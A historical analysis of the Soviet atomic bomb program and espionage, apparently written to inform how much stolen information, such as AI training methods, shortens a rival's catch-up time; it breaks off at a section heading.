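# Nuclear weapons programs as evidence on how much transferred information shortens catch-up

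## What does a country need to build a bomb, and which parts can information replace?

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a very fast chain reaction. The United States built the first ones during World War II in a secret program called the Manhattan Project. It exploded one in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan three weeks later. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six in the 1980s and later dismantled them, while Sweden and Iraq started programs that never produced a weapon.

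Every country after the first had an example to follow, and many had more than that. Soviet spies copied American documents. Other governments received reactors, plants, training and, in one reported case, finished bomb material. The nuclear record is therefore one of the few places to study how much faster a country catches up when it gets part of the answer from another. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, because a rival that stole the method for training a leading AI model would still have to carry it out. Whether the comparison is useful depends on what building a bomb involves and how much of that work information can replace.

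### The parts of a weapons program

A program begins with a political decision, which can take a long time to reach. Dennis recounts in *The Less Apparent Component* that Vannevar Bush, who organized American war research, created three scientific committees to study whether a fission weapon was feasible. Bush asked President Roosevelt to back a full-scale effort only after the third committee reported that a weapon might be ready within a reasonable time. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, concludes that the main long-run barriers to the spread of the bomb are institutional. A government has to believe that the weapon serves its interests and be able to run a large secret project for years.

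The program then needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is almost entirely a form that cannot sustain the chain reaction, so a country has to enrich it, which means concentrating the rare form that can. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the used fuel.

A country also needs a workable design. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of fissile material into another, so that together they are enough for an explosive chain reaction. An implosion weapon uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core of fissile material until it is dense enough for such a reaction.

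All of this depends on people and industry. Dennis's list of requirements includes physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage very large construction projects, and a place to test the device. A test is not always essential, however. The United States tested its implosion design but used its gun-type bomb without testing it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could be confident in a simple fission weapon without a nuclear test. Tests still matter for the history because a test is usually the first event that outsiders can date.

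Producing fissile material usually takes most of the effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.89 billion through 1945, in the money of the time, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, cost $74 million, or about 4 percent of the total. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) puts the share spent on producing material at about 80 percent.

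High spending on one part of a program doesn't mean that part took the longest, but the American schedule also suggests that the design was ready before the material. According to Dennis, the United States left its gun-type bomb untested because it could not produce enough uranium for another before January 1946.

Designing a bomb on paper is much easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) considered a blueprint for an early atomic bomb to be within the reach of most states, and noted that American college students had produced plausible ones from unclassified information. In the 1960s, the US government's Livermore weapons laboratory tested this by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources, and they succeeded (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*).

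Building a bomb is hard even for a country that has the material, which the physicists of 1942 did not expect. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to bother joining, because the bomb would be simple to put together once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie tells this story in *Knowing Machines*, in a chapter written with his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi. Most of what went wrong was engineering that nobody had expected to be a problem. In 1944, for instance, the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors would not work in a gun-type weapon, and had to abandon a design it had been counting on. The students produced only a blueprint, which is a small part of making a weapon, and never had to build one.

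### What one country can get from another

Outside help, whether given or stolen, comes in five kinds.

- The knowledge that the thing is possible. The Americans did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942, well after Roosevelt's first approval, and they could not be sure that implosion would work until they tried it. Everyone since Hiroshima has known that a bomb can work. MacKenzie adds that earlier programs also give later ones an idea of how hard the task is. This may have been a very valuable piece of information, but the later record cannot show how valuable, because every later program had it.

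- Documents, such as drawings, measurements, reports and written procedures. The Soviet Union received these from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and others. Documents are cheap to copy, and the owner may never notice the loss.

- Equipment, from machine tools up to whole reactors. India's first weapons-grade plutonium came out of a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and France provided Israel's facilities at Dimona, as Grape and colleagues recount.

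- Material, meaning the enriched uranium or plutonium itself. A country that gets enough of it can skip the largest part of the work. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, along with blueprints.

- Experienced people. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that skilled weapon designers from the established nuclear powers could speed up a new program considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work. In practice the people have seldom been foreigners. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programs almost always relied on their own nationals, many of whom had trained in laboratories abroad and come home.

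These five differ in the kind of knowledge they carry. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by doing the work, and documents convey it poorly or not at all. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, use the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but hardly anyone can explain how, and no one teaches a child with a list of instructions.

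Documents carry only explicit knowledge, while people also carry tacit knowledge. Equipment falls in between, since a good machine can do work that once required manual skill, but someone still has to learn to run it. Iraq bought nuclear equipment more successfully than most countries, but Mackenzie and Spinardi report that it still needed time to learn to operate it. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which seems fair, though the term doesn't specify how much the lack slows a program.

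Information can replace some of the design work and, in every other part of the program, some of the search for methods that work. The Manhattan Project funded several enrichment processes and a plutonium route at the same time because no precedent showed which would succeed. A country that knew the results could build fewer plants. It would still have to build those plants, find uranium for them, and wait while they ran, and information could not shorten that wait by much.

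### How to count the time saved

Catch-up time is the time from a follower's decision to build something to the day the follower matches what the leader already has. Time saved is how much a given transfer shortens catch-up time. Residual delay is the catch-up time that remains after the follower has received the transfer.

Catch-up time is hard to measure because a weapons program often has no clear start or finish. South Africa approved a program on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1971, and international inspectors could only estimate that it turned military around 1974. India began theoretical work on nuclear explosions around 1964 and exploded a device in 1974, but according to Grape and colleagues it had no usable weapons until the late 1980s. India therefore took about ten years or more than twenty to catch up, depending on whether the measure is a test explosion or a usable weapon.

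The parts of a nuclear weapons program run in parallel. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a country can do the non-nuclear work well before it has any fissile material, as Iraq did. The slowest necessary task therefore sets the finishing date, and this report calls that task the bottleneck. Project managers speak of the critical path, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US government's auditors, defines as the longest path through the sequence of activities. Tasks off this path have slack, meaning that they can slip by some amount without delaying the end. For the same reason, finishing them early does not bring the end any closer.

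An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the value of a theft. Suppose design takes 3 years and getting the material takes 4, both start on the same day, and assembly and testing take another half a year once both are done. The catch-up time is the longer of the first two tasks plus half a year, or 4.5 years. The table shows how different kinds of help at the start would affect that time.

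| Help received | Design (years) | Material (years) | Assembly and testing (years) | Catch-up time (years) | Time saved (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | – |
| Stolen designs | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Some help with material | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| More help with material | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Stolen designs and more help with material | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

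The stolen designs remove two years of work but don't shorten the program, because the designers finish early and then wait for the material. Without the designs, help that takes one year off the material work shortens the program by a year. Taking off a second year saves no more time, because design is now the bottleneck. At that point, the stolen designs would save a year. The time a document saves therefore depends on what else the country has.

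Residual delay can mislead in a similar way, because a bomb can follow soon after a theft that did not help. Suppose a country steals the designs two years into its project and finishes two and a half years later. The short delay makes the theft look useful, even if the country would have finished on the same day without it.

American estimates for Iran have followed this pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, US intelligence thought it would need a year to build the weapon itself. The limits kept Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium. Iran could do both at once, so the estimate for a bomb was about one year. By March 2022, the limits no longer held, and US officials estimated that Iran could produce the uranium in as little as a week. A month later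 they still estimated about a year for the weapon work, so the total time to a bomb had hardly changed. Others thought the weapon work would go faster, and the Arms Control Association put it at about six months for the period before the airstrikes of June 2025. On either estimate, the weapon work had become the bottleneck.

Real programs are also more flexible than the example. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, modeled such a program as an industrial project. In their model, a country can speed up critical tasks by adding resources or switch to a faster technology at a higher cost. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, used a similar model to find which delays would hurt a program most if its managers could see each one and change their plans. A government that receives its designs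 from outside can also change its plans, moving engineers and money to the material work, and then the designs do save some time. The zero in the table assumes that nobody does this, so it is a lower limit. The true figure depends on whether design and material work need the same people, because freeing physicists from design does little for a project that lacks uranium ore.

All of this assumes that someone knows how long each task would have taken without the help. Nobody knows this for real programs, because each ran only once. The Soviet Union, for example, built its first bomb using stolen documents, so any figure for the time they saved depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without them.

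Forecasts from the period offer one estimate of how long a program would have taken without help. In 1946 the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe believed that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stolen secrets, as Time's *World War III Preview* reported. The Soviet test came in 1949. The gap between that forecast and the test does not reliably show how much time stolen secrets saved, because the forecast was a round number about industrial nations in general and may have been wrong. Comparing countries that had help with countries that had none has a different problem. Suppliers choose whom to help, and the countries they choose may differ in money, industry or determination from those that work alone. Any of those differences could also change the finishing date.

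## What did Soviet spies obtain, and what did Soviet scientists still have to do?

Soviet physicists were working on fission before the Soviet Union had any stolen documents. In 1939 and 1940, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. In 1941, they calculated in unpublished work that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, describes this research in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Most of the research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, but the Soviet Union still had physicists who knew enough to judge the stolen reports when they began to arrive.

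### From the first report to the first test

The first important document Soviet spies obtained was a July 1941 report by the MAUD Committee, a British government committee of six physicists. The committee concluded that a bomb was possible with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and might take two or three years. John Cairncross, secretary to the minister who supervised British atomic work, passed the report to Soviet intelligence, and it reached Moscow that October.

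The Soviet government did nothing with the committee's findings. German armies were approaching Moscow, and a weapon three years away would not help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the British had planted the information. President Roosevelt heard the same findings that month and told Vannevar Bush to go ahead and explore the idea.

On September 28, 1942, Stalin ordered uranium research to resume and requested a report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, first saw the intelligence that autumn. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had written the British report.

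Kurchatov had little to work with when his new institute, Laboratory No. 2, opened in April 1943. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists his starting resources as 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. A year later the laboratory had about 100 staff, including support workers. In September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent a month studying 3,000 new pages of foreign material. He called the state of the Soviet work "completely unsatisfactory" and singled out raw materials and uranium enrichment as the worst problems. Beria took charge of the project that December, but as late as May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people.

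Stolen documents had been arriving for almost four years before the Soviet Union made a serious attempt to build a bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima, which was public knowledge, changed Stalin's mind. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the attack, he signed a decree that made the bomb the country's highest priority. In January 1946, he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

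The first Soviet experimental reactor started on December 25, 1946, about four years after the first American one. A much larger reactor for producing plutonium followed in June 1948 near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium implosion bomb that followed the American design. It was about as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

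The Soviet Union took seven years to catch up if we count from Stalin's order of 1942, and four if we count from the decree of 1945. The later date fits the definition of catch-up time better, because the 1942 order was only to investigate whether a bomb was possible. Ending the count in 1949 also favors the Soviet Union, which by then had matched only what the Americans had in July 1945. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, puts the American arsenal of 1949 at 235 weapons. By the end of that year, American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, and the Soviet Union had 19.

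### What the spies at Los Alamos could know

Historians have identified four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist, was by far the best placed. He had joined the British project and moved to the United States with a British team in late 1943. At first he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through a barrier with tiny holes. He developed the theory of the control system for the American diffusion plant, as Los Alamos historian Alan Carr notes in *Oscar Seborer* (2020). In 1944, Fuchs moved to Los Alamos and joined the theoretical division. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend meetings on other divisions' work, and he knew something about every major part of the laboratory.

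Holloway considers two things that Fuchs sent from Los Alamos especially important. One was a warning that some plutonium atoms split on their own, which sets off the chain reaction too early in a gun-type weapon. This problem had ended work on the American plutonium gun, and it was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Without the warning, they would probably have learned of it only after they had a working reactor in December 1946, and they might have spent the time until then on the wrong design.

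The other was a detailed description of the implosion bomb, which Fuchs supplied in June 1945. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, says he included a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions.

Theodore Hall and David Greenglass saw less. Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was a junior physicist on the plutonium bomb. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence while on leave in the fall of 1944. Greenglass was an Army machinist who made models of parts for the implosion system. He knew the shapes of some of those parts but understood little of the physics.

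The three men were more useful together because Moscow could compare accounts of the same device from a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist. An intelligence service with only one source can't easily tell whether he is exaggerating, mistaken or working for the other side. The historian John Earl Haynes makes this point in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017). He also names sources outside Los Alamos. Russell McNutt was an engineer with the company that designed the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and George Koval worked on radiation safety there. The list is probably incomplete, because much less has come out of the archives of Soviet military intelligence, which ran Koval, than out of the KGB's.

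Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified the fourth Los Alamos spy only in 2019, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. He was Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who had studied electrical engineering. In January 2020, the *New York Times* reported that Seborer's knowledge "most likely surpassed" that of the other three spies and had been crucial to how quickly the Soviet Union copied the bomb.

Carr rejected this. The laboratory's records show that Seborer arrived in December 1944 and worked in a group that developed the circuit for firing the bomb's detonators. His superiors later lent him to a team that measured test explosions. Laboratory rules limited technicians to the information they needed for their own tasks. Carr concluded that Seborer could have known a few electronic components very well and something about how crews assembled the weapon, but would have known nothing about producing plutonium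 or enriching uranium and little about the physics of the bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) takes the same view.

This argument concerns what Seborer had access to, and nobody knows what he took. Isidore Needleman, the lawyer who passed on his material, wrote that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But Needleman was not a physicist, and a 1947 KGB message said his group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suspect that the group had earlier supplied Soviet military intelligence, which would explain the contradiction, but their evidence is circumstantial.

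Carr still has the better case, because Fuchs understood both implosion and uranium enrichment, and none of Seborer's jobs would have taught him about either. The dispute also matters less for the timing than the headlines suggested, since Moscow had Fuchs's description by June 1945. A second account of the same device could make Soviet designers more confident or fill in a detail, but it couldn't save them work that Fuchs's description had already saved.

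Some of the useful information was public. In August 1945, the US government published its account of the project, the Smyth Report. Chernyshev notes that a Soviet edition of 30,000 copies followed in 1946.

### How Kurchatov used the documents

Very few Soviet scientists knew that the stolen documents existed. Kurchatov could not show them to his colleagues, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars as if the ideas were his own, and the physicists then did the research themselves. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition, though other scientists assumed that a second secret group was working on the same problems. Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory from 1946, saw some of the material but told his staff nothing about it. Many of them learned of the documents only when the history became public around the end of the Soviet period.

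In a letter quoted by Carnegie Quarterly, Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". For example, in a memorandum that Russia's foreign intelligence service declassified in October 2025, he reported that the foreign scientists had chosen diffusion to enrich uranium. This surprised the Soviet physicists, who believed that centrifuges were much better and that diffusion would hardly work for heavy elements. Their own early research had dealt only with centrifuges, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025).

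Beria, however, suspected from the beginning that the intelligence was disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into wasting huge resources, one KGB officer recalled. He didn't trust his own scientists either. On a visit to the plutonium plant, he asked how he could know that the metal in front of him was plutonium. Anatoly Alexandrov, the physicist showing it to him, invited him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. After the 1949 Soviet test, he drove to find a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this explosion had looked the same.

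Stories like these may explain the common claim that Beria used the stolen documents mainly to check his scientists' work. The claim is partly true. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, write that the intelligence saved Soviet physicists from mistakes on some matters. Chernyshev describes Kurchatov comparing the intelligence with Soviet data. Kurchatov could do this because most of the physicists had reached their results without seeing the documents.

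In most of the checking that historians describe, however, Soviet scientists were testing the intelligence rather than using it to test their own work. Khariton's team "had to check everything for themselves", in Holloway's words, because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that the intelligence would have been useless without calculations and proof by Soviet physicists. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because of pressure to finish quickly. The documents were mainly a guide and a plan to copy, and their use as a check on Soviet work seems to have been secondary.

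All this checking took time, so the project cannot have saved as much time as it would have if its scientists had read the documents openly. Stalin and Beria also gave up effort they could have saved by skipping methods that had failed in America. Haynes argues that espionage identified these methods, so the Soviet Union did not have to repeat them. But Holloway says that the Soviet project, like the American one, pursued every path in order to finish as soon as possible. It worked on plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time and also developed a second type of reactor. A government that distrusts its information, or is in a great hurry, may pursue several methods even when it has intelligence about which ones failed.

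Stolen information can also be wrong. In 1948, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an account of early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that a fission bomb sets off. The Soviet authorities set up two groups of physicists to study such a weapon. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, while the group that included Andrei Sakharov did not. Sakharov came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. Soviet work on the American idea continued until early 1954 without producing a workable design. Fuchs had copied the idea faithfully, but Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the Americans had been wrong about it too. With only two groups, the comparison does not prove much.

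Russians have argued bitterly over who deserves credit for the first bomb. Former intelligence officers have stressed the stolen documents, while Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, answered that physicists had made the bomb. Both sides have reputations to defend, and Chernyshev, like Kovalchuk and colleagues, works for an institution that grew out of the project. Khariton's admission that the first bomb was a copy is more believable because it went against his own interest. He also wrote that the Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs, as Carr reports. The evidence supports both the claim that Fuchs supplied the design and the claim that Soviet scientists did most of the work.

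### What the documents could not supply

The project's worst shortage was uranium. In July 1943, Kurchatov said the country needed to accumulate 100 tons in the next two years. His laboratory had started with 20 kilograms. By the spring of 1944, he reported that the theoretical work was complete and that practical work could not begin without uranium. In August 1945, after years of successful espionage, the Soviet government still didn't know where its uranium would come from. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and one mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce much.

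In May 1945, the Soviet Union sent a group of scientists to Germany to see what remained of the German nuclear project. Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt and shipped it home. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said this saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

That figure comes from one man's memory of another man's estimate, and saving a year on the first reactor did not necessarily save a year on the bomb. Still, it is as large as the saving that Kovalchuk and colleagues credit to all the intelligence together. It is also easier to believe than most such figures, because the material directly eased the uranium shortage that was holding up the reactor. Another 3,000 pages of documents would not have done so.

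The Americans tried to stop this kind of transfer. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to become part of the Soviet zone of Germany. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered the bombing that destroyed a plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German project. In December 1945, Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but he had underestimated how much uranium there was to find. In 1946, Soviet prospectors discovered very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, mountains in the Soviet zone, and most of the uranium for the early Soviet project came from Eastern Europe.

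For four years Moscow did little with its intelligence, including the MAUD report. Chernyshev argues that a crash program before August 1945 would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because the country had no natural uranium. His argument is persuasive for the German ore, which the Soviet Union could not have reached before the end of the war, but weaker for ore from Central Asia. The government had ordered uranium mining as early as November 1942, and with more people and money the miners there might have produced a useful amount before 1945.

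Once the uranium was available, the Soviet Union had to build an industry to process it. Factories had to extract uranium from the ore and turn it into metal, and others had to make large amounts of very pure graphite for the reactors. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working for the project in some way. Holloway gives a rough breakdown:

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
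| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium center and similar sites | about 100,000 |

These numbers are from two years after the first test, when the program had grown, so the proportions are more useful than the totals, which overstate what the first bomb required. About half of the workers were searching for or mining uranium, and only about one in six worked in the laboratories and plants where stolen technical information could help. Many were forced to work, including prisoners who mined uranium in Central Asia and constructed the building for the production reactor.

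Even with a design to follow, the plants were hard to run. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that problems with plutonium production shut the project's first production reactor for a year. He was speaking from memory, and the shutdown was probably shorter, because the test took place only 14 months after the reactor started in June 1948. In that time the reactor also had to produce the plutonium for the bomb, and a chemical plant had to extract it.

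Enrichment went worse, and it is the clearest Soviet example of knowing which method worked and still needing years to make it work. Kurchatov knew from the intelligence that diffusion was the method to use, and in July 1943 he asked for design work on a diffusion machine to begin. Fuchs had helped design the American plant, and McNutt worked for the company that designed it. Soviet spies probably covered few parts of the American project better than this one. Yet the Soviet Union obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951, about eight years after Kurchatov's request and two years after the first plutonium bomb. Some of the delay came from the war, when the project had few people and little money, but almost six years came after the crash program began. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun-type weapon if enriched uranium had been available in time.

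The project was also short of trained people. Chernyshev counts just over 340 physicists in the main Soviet physics institutes at the end of 1945, of whom about 140 worked on nuclear questions. Just over 100 people worked in radiochemistry, the field needed to separate plutonium. The government created new university faculties, which were producing 760 specialists for the project by 1949 and 1,200 in 1950. Most of them must have arrived too late to help much with the first bomb.

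German specialists filled some of the gap. The Soviet Union took about 200 of them after the war, some to work on uranium enrichment and some on tasks outside the bomb project. According to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, the country lacked the scientists and facilities for an adequate program of its own. The best documented contribution is that of Nikolaus Riehl, a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the Soviet reactors. The Germans already had practical experience in producing and casting the metal by the end of the war, according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. Riehl was the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labor after the 1949 test.

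The Germans' overall contribution is disputed. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, writes that Americans in the 1950s often portrayed the Russians as dependent on a few captured Germans. That is unlikely for the bomb as a whole, because Kurchatov had been working on his reactor since 1943, before any of the Germans arrived, and the bomb's design came from Los Alamos.

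The Soviet schedule shows how hard it was to foresee all this work. The test of August 1949 shocked Americans by coming so early, but it was late by Soviet plans. Kurchatov's first schedule called for a bomb in 1947. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet that date, and the schedule then slipped again. Political pressure may have shaped the original target, since Stalin wanted the bomb as soon as possible, but Holloway thinks Kurchatov was simply too optimistic. Kurchatov had been studying the intelligence since 1942 and had a detailed description of a working bomb by 1945, yet he still underestimated the remaining work by about two years.

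## How many years did espionage save the Soviet Union?

By most published estimates, stolen information brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to three years. Researchers can reach such a number in four ways: asking the people who took part, comparing the project with the Manhattan Project, comparing the test date with American forecasts, and working out which tasks held the project up. The last is the most useful because it shows which stolen information could have changed the date, but it still leaves a wide range.

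### The published figures

The earliest estimates came from Americans after Fuchs confessed in early 1950. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, indicated that Fuchs might have advanced the Soviet project by as much as a year, and Groves also thought it might be a year. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) reports both opinions. It was written by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the American program. The staff's own estimate was at least 18 months for the combined effect of Fuchs, Greenglass, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. The study also quotes William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer who had visited wartime Los Alamos. He reported that Fuchs's former colleagues there admitted to at least a year,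 but his own estimate was at least three years and possibly ten.

The main Soviet estimate comes from Khariton, who told The Independent at the age of 89 that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years" (Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*). In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that Western spies together may have saved about two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* mentions an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

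Writers usually cite Holloway for a saving of one to two years. But the Carnegie Quarterly summary of his book gives 1951 or 1952 as the likeliest date for a Soviet bomb made without any help from spies. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so those dates imply a saving of 16 months to more than three years.

| Who | When | Time saved | What the figure covers and rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
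| Oppenheimer | By 1951 | Up to 1 year | Fuchs alone; personal judgment |
| Groves | By 1951 | Perhaps 1 year | Fuchs alone; personal judgment |
| Laurence | By 1951 | 3 to 10 years | Fuchs alone; personal judgment |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | At least 18 months | Four people; comparison with the American project |
| Khariton | Early 1990s | 2 to 3 years | The stolen American plans; his own experience |
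| Federation of American Scientists | 1994 | About 2 years | All Western spies; "some estimates" |
| Carnegie Quarterly, on Holloway's book | 1995 | 16 months to over 3 years | All intelligence; "best estimates" |
| History Today | Undated | 6 months to 2 years | Fuchs alone; one unnamed estimate |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | 2025 | About 1 year | All intelligence; judgment of Russian authors |

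These figures agree less than they seem to. Some cover only Fuchs, while others cover every spy. The committee's staff estimated the progress of the whole Soviet program, including its ability to build up an arsenal, not just the date of the first test. Three of the figures are based on estimates by unnamed people, so "about two years" may be popular partly because it has been repeated.

Several people who know the subject well give no number. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, considers the saving very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled technical intelligence for the Soviet Union in wartime London, said only that espionage saved time.

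### What the participants could know

In June 1951, a member of the British Parliament asked Prime Minister Clement Attlee about publishing the American study in Britain. According to Hansard (1951), the record of parliamentary debates, Attlee answered that the government could only imagine what the Soviet Union knew, "because we cannot know". Similarly, Oppenheimer and Groves knew what Fuchs had seen and how long Los Alamos had taken to work it out, but not how Soviet scientists had used it or what else had slowed the Soviet project.

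Most Soviet scientists were also poorly placed to judge how much espionage had helped, because they had never seen the stolen documents. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, describe a reunion of the Soviet project's veterans that year at which speaker after speaker denied any help from foreign intelligence. Reed and Kramish question whether the speakers would have known, since Kurchatov passed on the stolen ideas as his own. Mark Kramer, who directed Cold War studies at Harvard, argues in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that espionage helped the scientists much more than they were willing to admit.

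Khariton had seen both the stolen documents and the Soviet work, and his estimate that espionage saved two or three years went against his own interest, as did his admission that the first Soviet bomb was a copy. But he ran the design laboratory, where the documents were most useful, and saving time there doesn't bring a test forward if the plutonium isn't ready.

He may also have been thinking of the second Soviet bomb. Before Hiroshima, his physicists were working on a design of their own, and some were reluctant to abandon it. Because Stalin was in a hurry, they copied the American bomb first. They tested a Soviet design on September 24, 1951, just over two years after testing the copy. If that date shows when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without the American plans, the plans saved about two years.

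The time between the first Soviet bomb, a copy of the American one, and the second, the Soviets' own design, probably doesn't show how much time espionage saved. According to Reed and Kramish, the designers began the second bomb only after they had the first. Without the copy, they could have concentrated on their own design from the start and perhaps finished it sooner. But building the copy must have taught them a great deal, and their own design could have taken longer without that experience. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

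The intelligence officers claimed less for espionage than one might expect. Barkovsky said at the reunion that the event had disproved the theory that espionage played the most important role. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, then a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service, similarly said in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it. Both men were crediting a rival institution, which makes their general point more convincing, but neither helps to estimate how many years espionage saved.

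### Comparing the project with the Manhattan Project

The United States built its first bomb in about three and a half years. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, notes that no country has done it faster since. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's decree. According to Reed and Kramish, the time from each country's first chain reaction to its first test was 31 months in the United States and 32 in the Soviet Union.

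The Soviet Union therefore took about as long with stolen documents as the Americans had taken without any. The documents may still have saved time, because the Soviet Union started from a worse position. It had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and much of its territory was in ruins. Without help, it would probably have been slower than the United States, but the size of that delay cannot be estimated from this comparison. The 32 months also exclude the work done before December 1946, and by then intelligence had already helped to make plutonium the preferred route.

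The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945, the American atomic project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. One of their main examples was uranium enrichment. The United States had built three plants, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion turned out to be far better than the others.

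But the Americans had worked on the three processes at the same time, so the unnecessary plants wasted more money than time. The example also has little to do with the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. It is better evidence that espionage made the Soviet program cheaper, or later helped the arsenal grow, than that it brought the first test forward by 18 months.

*The spy who changed everything* (2017), a book extract in Salon, compares a claimed saving of two years with the three years that its author says the United States needed to build a bomb. But the saving should be compared with the time the Soviet Union would have needed without espionage, which would have been longer than the American program took. Two years would therefore be less than two-thirds of the total.

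### Why an early test does not measure espionage

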